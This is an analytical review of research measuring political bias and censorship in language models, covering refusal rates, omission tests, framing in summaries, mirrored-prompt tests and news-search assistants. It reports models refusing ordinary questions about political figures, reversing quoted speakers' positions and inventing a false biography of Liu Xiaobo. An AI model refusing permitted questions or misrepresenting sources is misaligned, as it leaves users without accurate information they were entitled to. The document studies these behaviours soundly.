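Noels and colleagues assume that the first two come from a separate filter around the model and the third from the model's training. The table shows how often eight of the models refused to answer, by the political figure's birthplace.

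| Model | China | Russia | United States | Other developed countries | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (China) | 5.8% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen (China) | 6.7% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Wenxiaoyan (China) | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| GigaChat (Russia) | 15.8% | 38.1% | 16.0% | 17.4% | 28.8% |
| YandexGPT (Russia) | 21.1% | 30.5% | 13.4% | 16.1% | 26.4% |
| Gemini (UI) (US) | 0.9% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 2.3% |
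| GPT-4o (US) | 1.2% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude (US) | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

Noels and colleagues conclude that censorship is mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience. The best evidence is GigaChat, from the Russian bank Sberbank, which refused 33.5% of prompts in Russian but only 7.5% of those in English. Nearly all of those refusals were canned. A filter that reacts mainly to Russian text would produce this pattern.

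The other cases are weaker. YandexGPT refused 27.0% of Russian prompts but also 26.1% of Spanish ones, even though Spanish is not the language of its home market. DeepSeek's 5.8% refusal rate for people born in China represents only about 20 answers, though one of them, about the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate Liu Xiaobo, was almost certainly avoidance. Wenxiaoyan, which its maker Baidu sells mainly inside China, refused no questions about people born there. According to the paper's discussion, Russian models refused questions about Chinese figures more often, but GigaChat refused them less often than questions about figures from any other region.

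Some responses were wrongly counted as refusals. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini (UI) replied that the name could mean an Irish revolutionary or an American astronaut, and the evaluator marked this helpful answer as a refusal. Mistral said it could not help with "Clara Petei", the researchers' misspelling of Clara Petacci, Mussolini's mistress. According to Noels and colleagues, the evaluator also sometimes counted responses stating that the model lacked information about the person. This may be why Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, and Claude and GPT-4o in Chinese. Error and canned refusals are therefore better evidence of a deliberate filter than generated ones.

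### The omission test

Finding an omission is harder because the researchers must first decide what an answer should contain. Noels and colleagues used a five-step method.

1. They drew up three sets of norms: the 17 UN Sustainable Development Goals, 28 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and 14 crimes under international conventions, such as genocide, corruption and the use of child soldiers.
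2. An evaluator model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each description and judged, for each norm, whether the text indicated that the person had advanced it, harmed it, done both or done neither. For a crime, the question was whether the person had fought it or committed it.
3. They called a positive finding praise and a negative one an accusation.
4. If at least 80% of the models with a valid description of the person included the same praise or accusation, it counted as expected.
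5. Any model whose description lacked it received a mark for soft censorship.

The test's definition of a fact is therefore quite broad. If one description of Stalin covers the purges and another covers the famine in Ukraine, the evaluator could record both as accusing him of crimes against humanity, and the test would not show that each had left out millions of deaths.

### What a majority can and cannot establish

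Under this standard, whether a model is marked for soft censorship can depend on which other models are included, even if its own description stays the same. Suppose 14 models describe Halloran, the fictitious health minister, and seven of them mention a conviction for bribery. With a threshold of 50%, the conviction is an expected fact, and the seven models that omit it each receive a mark. If one of the models that mention it is removed, only six of 13 (46%) mention it, so the conviction is no longer expected and all seven marks disappear.

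Even if no one redesigns the panel, it differs from one political figure to the next, because a model that refuses or hallucinates drops out of the count for that person.

The 80% threshold is less sensitive to a missing model. With 14 valid descriptions, 12 must mention the conviction, and if one of those 12 drops out, the share is still 11 of 13, or 85%. A mistake by the evaluator has a larger effect. If it overlooks the conviction in one of the 12 descriptions, the share falls to 11 of 14, or 79%, and the omission by the other two models goes undetected.

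A high threshold also hides omissions that several models share. If the panel's three Chinese models (DeepSeek, Qwen and Wenxiaoyan) left out an accusation against a Chinese leader in English and the other 11 models included it, the share would again be 79%, and the test would mark none of the three. If DeepSeek refused to answer and the other two still left the accusation out, the share would be 11 of 13, and the test would mark Qwen and Wenxiaoyan. In Chinese, with nine models at most, two omissions are enough to keep an accusation off the list. So the test works best when only one model omits an accusation, but a government rule that applied to every Chinese developer would be more likely to make all three omit it.

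The results may show signs of this. At least one accusation of a crime was expected for 25% of the people born in other Asian countries, but for only 16% of those born in China (9 of 57). The Chinese models may have kept some accusations below the threshold, or the models may have disagreed more about those born in China. Noels and colleagues released their data, so a researcher could lower the threshold to 75%, or 11 of the 14 models, and see whether new omissions appear.

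The threshold does have one benefit that the paper doesn't mention. Noels and colleagues warn that a mostly Western panel might exaggerate the omissions of non-Western models. But when all 14 models give valid descriptions, a fact counts as expected only if at least three of the five Chinese and Russian models mention it, even if all nine Western models do. With a threshold of 50%, the Western models could have made a fact expected on their own.

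No threshold lets the test detect a true fact that most models wrongly omit. If only three of the 14 mentioned Halloran's conviction, the test would not mark the 11 that left it out or credit the three that included it. Worse, if 12 models repeated a false story that Halloran took bribes and two left it out because it is false, the test would mark the two accurate models for soft censorship. Models that learned from much the same text could easily share such a mistake, and Kim and colleagues' work on multiple-choice questions suggests that they often do. Noels and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between models can reinforce shared blind spots.

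The study could have used the Wikipedia summaries as a second standard. It had one for every person in every language but used them only to check that a response described the right person. If the evaluator had judged the summaries against the same norms, it would have caught accusations that appear in Wikipedia but that most models leave out. Wikipedia has gaps and slants, and the models were probably trained on it, but a fact that appears there and in only three of 14 answers is worth investigating.

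### Omissions by model and region

The main results are about crimes and use only answers in English, the one language that all 14 models support. At least one accusation was expected for 641 people. When the regional figures are pooled, Wenxiaoyan left out an expected accusation for about 18% of these people, while the other 13 models did so for between 6% and 10%. Noels and colleagues also name Claude and YandexGPT as models with high omission rates, but on this measure Claude's rate is about the same as GPT-4o's, and YandexGPT's is about the same as Gemini's.

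Chance alone could produce omission rates like these. Suppose every model mentions a certain accusation 90% of the time, independently of the others. In 84% of cases, at least 12 of the 14 models will mention it, so it will count as expected. In those cases, an average of 1.03 models will omit it, an omission rate of 7.4% per model. Among the English results for crimes, only Wenxiaoyan's overall omission rate is clearly too high for chance to explain.

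Wenxiaoyan's answers were also short. Noels and colleagues report that DeepSeek's descriptions were nearly three times as long as those of Wenxiaoyan, Claude and YandexGPT. Shorter descriptions have less room for both accusations and praise. Wenxiaoyan's omission rate for expected praise was about 22%, even higher than its rate for accusations, which fits brevity better than an effort to protect reputations. But length is probably not the whole explanation, because Claude's answers were about as short and it omitted accusations much less often.

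The results by birthplace support very few conclusions. Noels and colleagues contrast Wenxiaoyan's low refusal rate for Chinese figures with its high level of soft censorship. In the English results for crimes, that level means Wenxiaoyan omitted accusations for three people out of nine and four items of praise out of ten. It omitted accusations against people from Africa (28%) and the rest of Asia (25%) almost as often. Grouping by birthplace also combines a country's leaders with their opponents, so an omitted accusation raises the same percentage whether it helps a leader's image or a dissident's.

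The April 2025 preprint by Noels and colleagues contains a more extreme result. In Spanish, LLaMA-3.2 left out expected accusations of harming a development goal for 20% to 55% of people, depending on the region, while the range for LLaMA-3.1 was 0% to 9%. A technical fault seems more likely than deliberate censorship, because it is hard to think of a policy that would make Meta censor one of its models so heavily in Spanish but not the other. Reading a few dozen of the answers would probably settle the question.

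According to the study's summary, models also typically show either hard or soft censorship, rarely both. The method itself produces some of this pattern, because a model that refuses to describe someone can't omit anything about them. The printed percentages fit a calculation that keeps those people in the denominator, so that each refusal lowers the reported omission rate. YandexGPT left out an expected accusation for one of 47 people born in Russia, but it refused 30.5% of questions about such people across all its languages.

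### A Gemini model as the judge

Gemini 2.0 Flash judged every description, including those by the two Gemini models in the panel. Models from one developer may use similar phrases, so the evaluator might detect an accusation more readily in Gemini's wording than in YandexGPT's, and record fewer omissions for the Gemini models. In English, the two Gemini models left out an expected accusation for about 9% and 7% of people, near the middle of the panel, which shows no obvious favouritism. This does not rule out a small advantage, because nobody knows what another judge would have found.

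The evaluator's training data is another possible source of error. The evaluator received the person's name along with instructions to rely only on the description. If a brief text said that Stalin had ruled "with an iron fist", the evaluator might still draw on its training data and record crimes against humanity. It would be less likely to do so for an obscure colonel described in the same words, so it would undercount omissions for the most famous people. Replacing the name with a fictional one, as Elbouanani and colleagues did for sentiment, would show how much this affects the results.

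Buyl and colleagues similarly used a member of their panel, GPT-4o, to check the answers against Wikipedia. They considered the risk negligible because GPT-4o only had to check whether an answer described the right person. Deciding whether a text implies a crime against humanity takes far more judgement. Noels and colleagues list the use of a language model to identify refusals as a limitation and suggest adding human judgement. For omissions, the simplest improvement would be to add a second evaluator model from a company outside the panel and have people check a sample of the cases where the two evaluators disagree.

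### Standards that do not need a panel

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu decided in advance what a correct answer must contain. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that she was arrested. An answer without the key components counted as completely inaccurate, regardless of what the other models wrote. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese, in 100 separate conversations each. When the questions were in Chinese, the rate of completely inaccurate answers was between 8% and 22% for the Chinese models and between 6% and 10% for the others.

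This standard can catch an omission that every model shares, and it also treats false answers differently. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu count such fabrications as a possible sign of censorship because they keep the correct information from the user. In the study of political figures, Noels and colleagues would have counted the same answer among the 8.8% they classed as hallucinations and excluded it from the analysis, since they thought it unlikely that a provider would steer a model towards making things up. They may be right about providers' intentions, but a user who gets this answer still doesn't have correct information about Liu.

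Pan and Xu also found far more refusals, with DeepSeek refusing about 36% of their questions in Chinese, compared with 1.5% of the Chinese prompts about political figures. The two studies used different versions of DeepSeek and different kinds of questions. Pan and Xu took theirs from events and pages that the Chinese government had censored and from human rights reports, while most of the 2,371 political figures have little to do with China. As a control, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive topics and found a much smaller gap between Chinese and other models. The same control would help with omissions, because a model that is merely brief should leave out as much about uncontroversial people as about controversial ones.

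A model's own reasoning can also serve as the baseline. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored, and compared the words in its reasoning with those in its answers. The model gave no reply on 12 topics. On another 72, its reasoning contained at least one keyword from the topic but its answer contained none. Neither happened on any of 20 comparison topics unrelated to China.

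Here the model had evidently processed the topic, so ignorance can't explain why the answer left it out, whereas it could explain why a biography fails to mention a crime. But keyword matching is crude, because an answer could discuss the subject in other words and still score zero, or repeat the keyword and say nothing of substance. The comparison also can't detect an omission if training has removed the fact from both the reasoning and the answer.

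## Summaries and articles written from the same supplied material

Some of the differences described so far could come from gaps in a model's knowledge or from its choice of event. Researchers can rule out both explanations by giving every model the same text. If an article about the sugar tax quotes the Treasury and the World Health Organization, and a model's summary mentions only the Treasury, the model left out a name that was in the text it was given.

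Researchers can then compare a model's summary with a person's summary of the same article, or check whether the model took the perspective they asked for. They can also send a model two opposite requests and compare the answers.

### One-sentence summaries of BBC articles

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) uses human summaries as the baseline. It analyses 15,499 summaries that 27 systems produced from articles in XSum, a collection of BBC news stories, each with a one-sentence human summary. With so little space, a system has to select what matters most.

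The results may not hold for current models. Pastorino and Moosavi took the summaries from two 2024 collections. Some of the systems that produced them, such as GPT-2 and T5, date from 2019, and the newest include GPT-4 and early versions of Claude and LLaMA.

A summary counts as framed if it presents the story from a recognisable angle, for example through loaded wording, blame or selective emphasis. This yes-or-no label doesn't identify the angle, unlike the fifteen frame dimensions. In one example, the human summary reports a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat in South African burgers and sausages. One system's summary instead described "a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals". Pastorino and Moosavi chose the example because the system's version adds a judgement. That version is also a bad summary because it doesn't say which animals were found, but the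 framing label doesn't record this fault.

A jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) labelled every summary by majority vote. An expert in linguistics and framing then labelled 320 of the summaries, settling doubtful cases with a second expert. The jury's agreement with the expert labels had a kappa of 0.616, about the same as Claude's average on the mpox frames. The 27 systems include GPT-3 and GPT-4, so some of the summaries the jury labelled also came from OpenAI models. Both collections of summaries come from research into whether models favour their own writing when acting as judges.

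Large, fluent systems such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA often framed their summaries more than the human writers did, while small, older ones often framed theirs less. Pastorino and Moosavi caution that the low framing rates partly reflect poor writing, because a garbled sentence may have no recognisable angle. A low rate therefore does not prove neutrality. Contrary to the overall trend, the larger versions within a model family framed slightly less than the smaller ones, so training probably matters more than size.

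Systems further trained on XSum had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower. This is unsurprising, since they were trained on BBC summaries and the study compared their output with BBC summaries.

The framing rates also varied by topic. The human writers framed about 53% of their summaries of political news, the highest of the six topics, and 31% of those on health and science, the lowest. Nearly all the large systems exceeded the human rate on politics, and many exceeded it on health and science.

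A panel average would have hidden this shared tendency. But the human rate is not a neutral standard either, since by this measure more than half of the BBC's political summaries are framed. The same systems might frame less often than a tabloid does. The rate also doesn't show which side a summary favours, so two systems that both frame 60% of their summaries could favour opposite sides.

In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, Trhlík and Stenetorp used 2,100 whole human-written articles as the baseline. From the articles' descriptions, they generated 56,700 more with nine models, three per model for each original. A description controls the content less than a full article does, because it sets the event but leaves the model to supply most of the details.

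### Correcting the jury's labels

The expert labels show how far to trust the jury. When the jury called a summary framed, the experts agreed in 77.8% of cases. When the jury called it not framed, the experts considered it framed in 16.3% of cases. Pastorino and Moosavi therefore count each "framed" label as 0.778 of a framed summary and each "not framed" label as 0.163. If s is the share of a system's summaries that the jury calls framed, then

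rate = 0.778s + 0.163(1 − s) = 0.163 + 0.615s

If the jury calls 60% of one system's summaries framed and 40% of another's, the corrected rates are 53.2% and 40.9%, which reduces the gap from 20 points to 12.3. Corrected rates can only range from 16.3%, when the jury calls none of a system's summaries framed, to 77.8%, when it calls all of them framed. The human rates of 53% for political summaries and 31% for those on health and science imply that the jury called about 60% and 24% of them framed, respectively.

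The formula can't change the order of the systems, because a higher raw share always gives a higher corrected rate. The small ranking changes that Pastorino and Moosavi mention between the raw and corrected results must have another cause.

The correction assumes that the jury's labels are equally reliable for every system. If the jury mislabelled GPT-4's polished style as framing, fewer than 77.8% of its "framed" labels for GPT-4 would be right, and the corrected rate would be too high. The expert sample is too small to check this, with 320 summaries from 27 systems, or about 12 per system. The experts also labelled only machine-written summaries, so the same percentages may not hold for human-written ones.

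Even if the jury made mistakes at the same rate with every system, its labels would understate the differences between systems. Suppose it detects 83% of framed summaries and wrongly flags 21% of the others. These rates are consistent with the published percentages if the jury called about half of the 320 summaries framed. By the formula for classifier errors used earlier for the mpox frames, the raw labels would then show only 62% of the real difference between two systems. A raw gap of 20 points would mean a real gap of about 32 points, not 12.3.

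The two corrections disagree because false alarms make up a larger share of the "framed" labels for a system that rarely frames. If only 20% of its summaries are framed, about half of the jury's "framed" labels for it are wrong. Counting each of those labels as 0.778 makes the system look more like the others than it is. The published gaps are therefore too small if the jury is equally strict with every system, but they could be wrong in either direction if it isn't. A hundred or more expert labels for each of a few important systems would allow better comparisons than 320 labels spread over 27 systems.

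### Length and an unlikely word count

Longer summaries were slightly more likely to be framed, with a correlation of 0.19. Pastorino and Moosavi report average lengths of 147 words for framed summaries and 83 for the rest, but these figures are probably character counts, equivalent to roughly 27 and 15 words. The summaries are only one sentence long, and the two South African examples have 18 and 19 words, or about 100 characters each.

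A correlation of 0.19 means length accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the labels. A share this low is possible even when one average is nearly twice the other, if lengths varied widely and some outputs were much longer than one sentence.

Length could still affect a comparison of systems, because a 27-word summary has room to describe something as a growing scandal, while a 15-word summary may only have room for the facts. Comparing only summaries of similar length would show how large the effect is.

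### Articles from a known mix of opinions

Yoo and Shin controlled the balance of opinion in the material they gave the models. For each article, a model got ten short interview statements on a political topic from named speakers. One, three, five, seven or nine of the ten leaned left, and the rest leaned right. The statements came from a public collection of paired left-wing and right-wing opinions, which GPT-3.5 had rewritten as blunt or guarded interview answers. Each model wrote five articles for every combination of 31 topics, five left-right mixes and two levels of bluntness, for a total of 1,550.

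Yoo and Shin knew which side was in the minority, so they could test whether a model gave both minorities the same treatment. Their score is

share of articles leaning left when the left is in the minority − share leaning right when the right is in the minority

A model that follows the majority equally often in both directions scores zero. If 40% of its articles leaned left when left-wing statements were in the minority, and 15% leaned right when right-wing statements were in the minority, the score would be 0.25.

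Before the models wrote any articles, Yoo and Shin also asked them to choose between opposing statements. The table compares those choices with the articles.

| Model | Left-leaning statement chosen | Articles leaning left | Articles leaning right | Minority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92% | 51.5% | 37.4% | 0.161 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 49.4% | 47.3% | −0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93% | 48.6% | 46.5% | 0.025 |
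| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 49.0% | 46.0% | 0.037 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 49% | 51.3% | 44.8% | 0.071 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 73% | 47.6% | 41.2% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95% | 62.1% | 34.8% | 0.254 |

A model's answers to direct questions poorly predicted the political slant of its articles. GPT-4o chose the left-leaning statement 98% of the time, but its articles leaned left and right almost equally often. Mistral-Small's answers showed no preference between the statements, yet slightly more of its articles leaned left than right.

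Yoo and Shin conclude that models keep their preferred view when it is in the minority and otherwise follow the majority. The evidence is clear for DeepSeek and GPT-3.5, weaker for Mistral-Small and borderline for Mixtral. The other three scores are indistinguishable from zero. The DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen2.5-32B with further training on text from DeepSeek-R1, so later training probably explains why it scores much higher than Qwen's own 32B model.

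Over the whole study, the models received as many left-wing statements as right-wing ones, so researchers can see that a split of 62% to 35% is lopsided without comparing it with the average for a panel of models.

### Why so few articles were neutral

When the ten statements were evenly split, only 11% of the articles came out neutral on average. The prompt and the scoring make this figure much less informative than it looks.

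Each model received a prompt to write as a reporter "who does not strive for neutral coverage". It could leave out statements that didn't suit its view, and its articles were meant to be engaging, persuasive or even polarizing. The paper's main text describes the role more mildly, as a journalist with no obligation to be neutral. A model that wrote a one-sided article was therefore following much of the prompt.

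The scoring also made it hard for an article to count as neutral. GPT-4o gave the headline −2, 0 or +2 points for leaning left, neutral or right, and did the same for the conclusion. Each quoted person added one point towards their own side, or three points towards the other side if the article had reversed their view. Only a total of zero counted as neutral. Each quoted person adds an odd number of points, and the headline and conclusion add an even number, so an article that quotes three people can't total zero. For example, an article with a neutral headline and conclusion that quotes two people from the left and one from the right scores −1 and counts as left-leaning.

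Yoo and Shin argue that the prompt introduced no bias, because every model produced unequal shares of left, neutral and right articles. But a prompt that discouraged neutral articles would also produce unequal shares. The differences between the models are better evidence, since all seven had the same prompt and scoring. Those differences still depend on the scoring by GPT-4o, which scored its own articles as well as the other models'.

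### Quotations that changed sides

Each statement had a named speaker, so Yoo and Shin could check every quotation against the original. Between 33% and 38% of each model's quotations reversed the speaker's position. In one article, Hannah supports a left-wing policy although her original statement leaned right. Two-thirds of DeepSeek's reversals turned a right-wing speaker into a left-wing one. For GPT-4o the figure was 52%, which is close enough to half to be chance.

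This problem would barely have shown up in a comparison with the panel average. The average rate is about 35%, and the models' rates range from 0.96 to 1.11 times that, so every model looks normal. The supplied statements are a much better standard, because a news article should never reverse what a source said.

The instructions contradicted each other, though. One required the models to quote word for word and mark any paraphrase, while another allowed them to "combine, reorder, or rewrite statements to fit your stance", so some of the reversals may come from models following the second instruction. Repeating the test with a prompt for an ordinary news article would be easy and would show how many reversals remain.

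Two people checked GPT-4o's scoring and agreed with it almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99 for the quotations. But they checked only 150 articles, all about immigration and all by Qwen2.5-72B. The reversals also affect the results for left and right articles, since each one counts three times as much as an accurate quotation. Part of DeepSeek's 62% may therefore reflect reversed quotations rather than the general slant of its articles.

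### Summaries from a requested perspective

Kennedy and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 full news articles, with equal numbers labelled left, centre and right by AllSides. They asked for four summaries of each article: one faithful to the article, one centrist, one from the left and one from the right. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the nine models, then labelled every summary left, centre or right. The table shows how often its label matched the request for six of the models.

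| Model | Left requested | Centre requested | Right requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 95.2% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 89.4% | 6.8% |

When the label didn't match, it was usually "centre", and summaries rarely ended up on the opposite side. Right-wing summaries matched less often than left-wing ones for all nine models, and for the four open models, no more than 17% of right-wing summaries matched.

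Kennedy and colleagues regard this drift to the centre as a failing that most models share. Some of it could come from Gemini, the judge. In a separate test in which the models labelled 12,000 original articles, Gemini and all the other commercial models overused the centre label. When Gemini calls a left-wing summary centrist, the summary may be bland or Gemini may have missed its slant. The same tendency could also have inflated the high scores for centrist summaries. Grok's results show that Gemini can recognise a strong slant, but not how well it recognises a mild one.

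For faithful summaries by the five commercial models, Gemini's label matched the AllSides label of the source article in only 41% to 44% of cases, when guessing would give 33%. Most of the shortfall seems to come from Gemini's labels or the AllSides labels, rather than from summaries losing the slant of the originals. Gemini's kappa of 0.205 on the original articles works out to only 47% correct, so even a summary that preserved the slant perfectly would probably have scored about 47%.

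The gap between left and right may likewise arise because models write weaker summaries from the right, or because Gemini is less likely to recognise a right-wing slant. Human readers or a second judge from another company could help distinguish between these explanations.

Kennedy and colleagues attribute the drift mainly to safety training that makes models cautious, and suggest that Grok is less restricted. They did not test this explanation, for example by comparing a model before and after safety training. Qwen 3 14B, a fairly small model, may simply be bad at imitating a political perspective.

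If the panel average were the baseline, Grok would look the most biased, even though it followed the left and right requests best. Comparing each summary with the request avoids this problem. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* points out that moderate opinions are political positions too, so the centre is not automatically neutral. A centrist summary of a left-wing article may read as balanced, but it misrepresents the article's argument.

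Kennedy and colleagues also announce a word-level analysis, citing the log-odds method of *Fightin' Words*, but the January 2026 version of their paper contains no results from it. The analysis would be valuable because the left-wing and right-wing summaries cover the same articles, so a word much more common in one set would reflect the requested perspective rather than the choice of story. Readers could also judge the words' slant themselves instead of relying on Gemini's three labels.

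### Opposite requests to the same model

In a mirrored-prompt test, researchers send the same model two requests that differ only in political side, such as an essay for the sugar tax and an essay against it, and compare the answers. The researchers supply no article, so the model chooses its own facts.

Comparing a model's essays for and against the same policy can reveal a slant that a panel average hides. Suppose a model cites four experts in its essay for a tax and one in its essay against it, and the panel average is five for the two essays combined. The model's ratio to the average is 1.0, even though it cited four times as many experts for one side. A model that cited one expert in each essay would have a ratio of only 0.4, even though it treated both sides the same.

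*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a large test of this kind. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics, with tasks such as persuasive essays, stories and jokes. One pair concerned Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could rate the first response better, the second better, or the two similarly helpful. According to Anthropic's technical account, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair counted as even-handed if the grader gave "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%.

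Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as about equal. It also measured how often the models acknowledged opposing views. Those rates were much lower, with Opus 4.1 doing so in 46% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. A model can therefore score well on even-handedness by arguing both sides without reservation.

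In the test, the Claude models had their usual system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), which included guidance on political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that this difference can affect the scores, though Gemini ranked first without a system prompt.

A company that uses its own model to grade its models needs an outside check. On a sample, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But most pairs were even-handed, so two graders would often agree by chance. Anthropic reports a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.55.

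The graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response only noted that the issue was complex, without attempting the task. Claude marked such pairs down. Claude's lower grade seems right, since a user who asked for an essay and got a remark about complexity received less help than the user who got the other response, but Llama's 66% still depends partly on the grader.

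Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These scores are almost the same as those of the older Claude models, and a test on which most models score over 90% can't distinguish well between them.

### Equal help with unequal framing

Outside researchers have run the same pairs on newer models. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90% for GPT-5.5, 82% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 53% for Grok 4.3. Grok 4.3's score is far below the 96% that Anthropic reported for Grok 4, but they are different models, and the two teams used different graders, which may account for some of the gap.

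Phan and colleagues, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, also built a test with 50 pairs of subjects that have similar roles on opposite sides, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. The models write for and against each. A judge model then compares the two texts for 38 techniques of slanted writing, such as cherry-picking evidence or using extreme examples to represent a group, and rates the pair as showing no, slight or frequent bias. A separate score measures how helpful each answer is.

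No commercial or other leading model reached 50% on this test of framing. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, compared with 90% on Anthropic's pairs. One of its pairs illustrates the kind of difference the test measures. When asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed harms under ten headings, including colonialism and hypocrisy, and attributed them to the religion and its institutions. When asked to criticise Islam, it refused to make a "blanket attack" and instead criticised particular laws, movements and interpretations. A reader who saw only one of these answers might have found it reasonable.

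The percentages depend on how strict the judge is, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that judge models differ over how much asymmetry counts as bias. They used GPT-5.5 as the judge, which was also one of the models under test, but found the same ranking with other judges. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that every model falls below a particular level.

Adding Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to Claude's prompt made the framing more balanced but the answers less helpful by about the same amount. A model can make two essays match by filling both with caveats, so the test needs to score helpfulness as well as balance.

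Training worked better than instructions. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding it for balanced and helpful answers. Its framing score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. The training and the test used the same list of techniques, so some improvement was expected. The rise from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's pairs is better evidence, because those prompts were quite different from the training prompts.

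Another developer separated the judges from the models more strictly. In a test of 556 mirrored pairs described in the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), two judge models from unaffiliated companies scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. After correcting for multiple comparisons with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the developers found no statistically robust difference in quality between the two sides in English. They note that the model's behaviour on political topics varied by language, so the English result may not hold in other languages.

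### When the two sides should not match

Tests that use mirrored prompts are based on the assumption that the two requests deserve equally good answers. That is sensible for a question of values, such as whether the state should discourage people from eating sugar, but it may not be for a question of fact. If nine out of ten studies had found that sugar taxes work, an honest essay against them would have fewer studies to cite, and a grader that compared the evidence in the two essays might give the model a lower score for being accurate.

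Choosing the pairs also involves judgement. Someone who thinks a model should be more careful about attacks on a religious minority than about attacks on a majority faith would not accept Islam and Christianity as a fair pair in the United States. The test can establish that GPT-5.5 treated the two religions differently. Phan and colleagues count this as bias because they define bias as inconsistency, but people who use a different definition might not.

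Finally, two balanced answers can still omit the same point. A model might write equally strong essays for and against the sugar tax without mentioning in either that a country could limit the sugar in drinks by law, and the pair would receive a perfect score. If researchers supplied an article that discusses such a limit, they could detect the omission by checking whether either essay mentions it.

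## Assistants that answer from live news

Many chatbots now search the web when someone asks about the news. They turn the question into search queries, read some of the results and write an answer. If one assistant names the Treasury in an answer about the sugar tax and another names the World Health Organization, the first may tend to write about money, or its search may have returned business news.

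In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) report testing six assistants in February 2026 on 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories in six languages. A BBC Hindi article gave the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English-language maritime reports put it at 10–12%. One model's search ranked the English-language reports higher, and the model repeated their figure. Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to classify the errors, and attribute over 70% of them to searches that found either nothing relevant or a page with different details. Names in an answer can also come from the pages a search finds, so entity and frame counts for an assistant that searches reflect both the model and its sources.

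### Three assistants and Google News

In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) isolated assistants' choice of sources. On seven days in May 2025, they asked GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, including the Gaza war and US tariffs. The instructions allowed only titles and links, so the 504 answers contain no text written by the assistants. They also collected Google News results on the same topics for comparison.

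| System | Links in total | Different outlets per topic | Links per outlet on a topic | Political lean of outlets, relative to Google News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 1,657 | 11.1 | 6.2 | Further right |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 13.1 | 4.0 | Further right |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 15.2 | 2.4 | Slightly further left |
| Google News | 1,677 | 19.8 | 3.5 | |

GPT-4o-Mini differed most clearly from Google News. It returned almost as many links but from little more than half as many outlets per topic, and it was the only assistant that spread its links significantly less evenly than Google News. Gemini returned only about five links per answer, half of what the prompt asked for. It also used fewer outlets than Google News, but that difference was not statistically significant. Minici and colleagues report that their results did not change when they accounted for the number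 of links.

Claude linked to fewer news sites and more official and campaigning ones, such as the White House, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Human Rights Watch. This would affect an entity count, because government web pages tend to name the government's own officials. An assistant that relies on such pages may name ministers more often than other assistants do, even if its writing does not otherwise favour them.

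Compared with the other systems, GPT-4o-Mini also gave more links and higher positions to 68 outlets that have partnerships with its developer, OpenAI. A partnership could make the assistant prefer an outlet, but it could also just give it access to articles that other systems can't read. Partnerships don't guarantee prominence, since *The Guardian* had announced one with OpenAI in February 2025, yet Google News showed it more than the assistants did.

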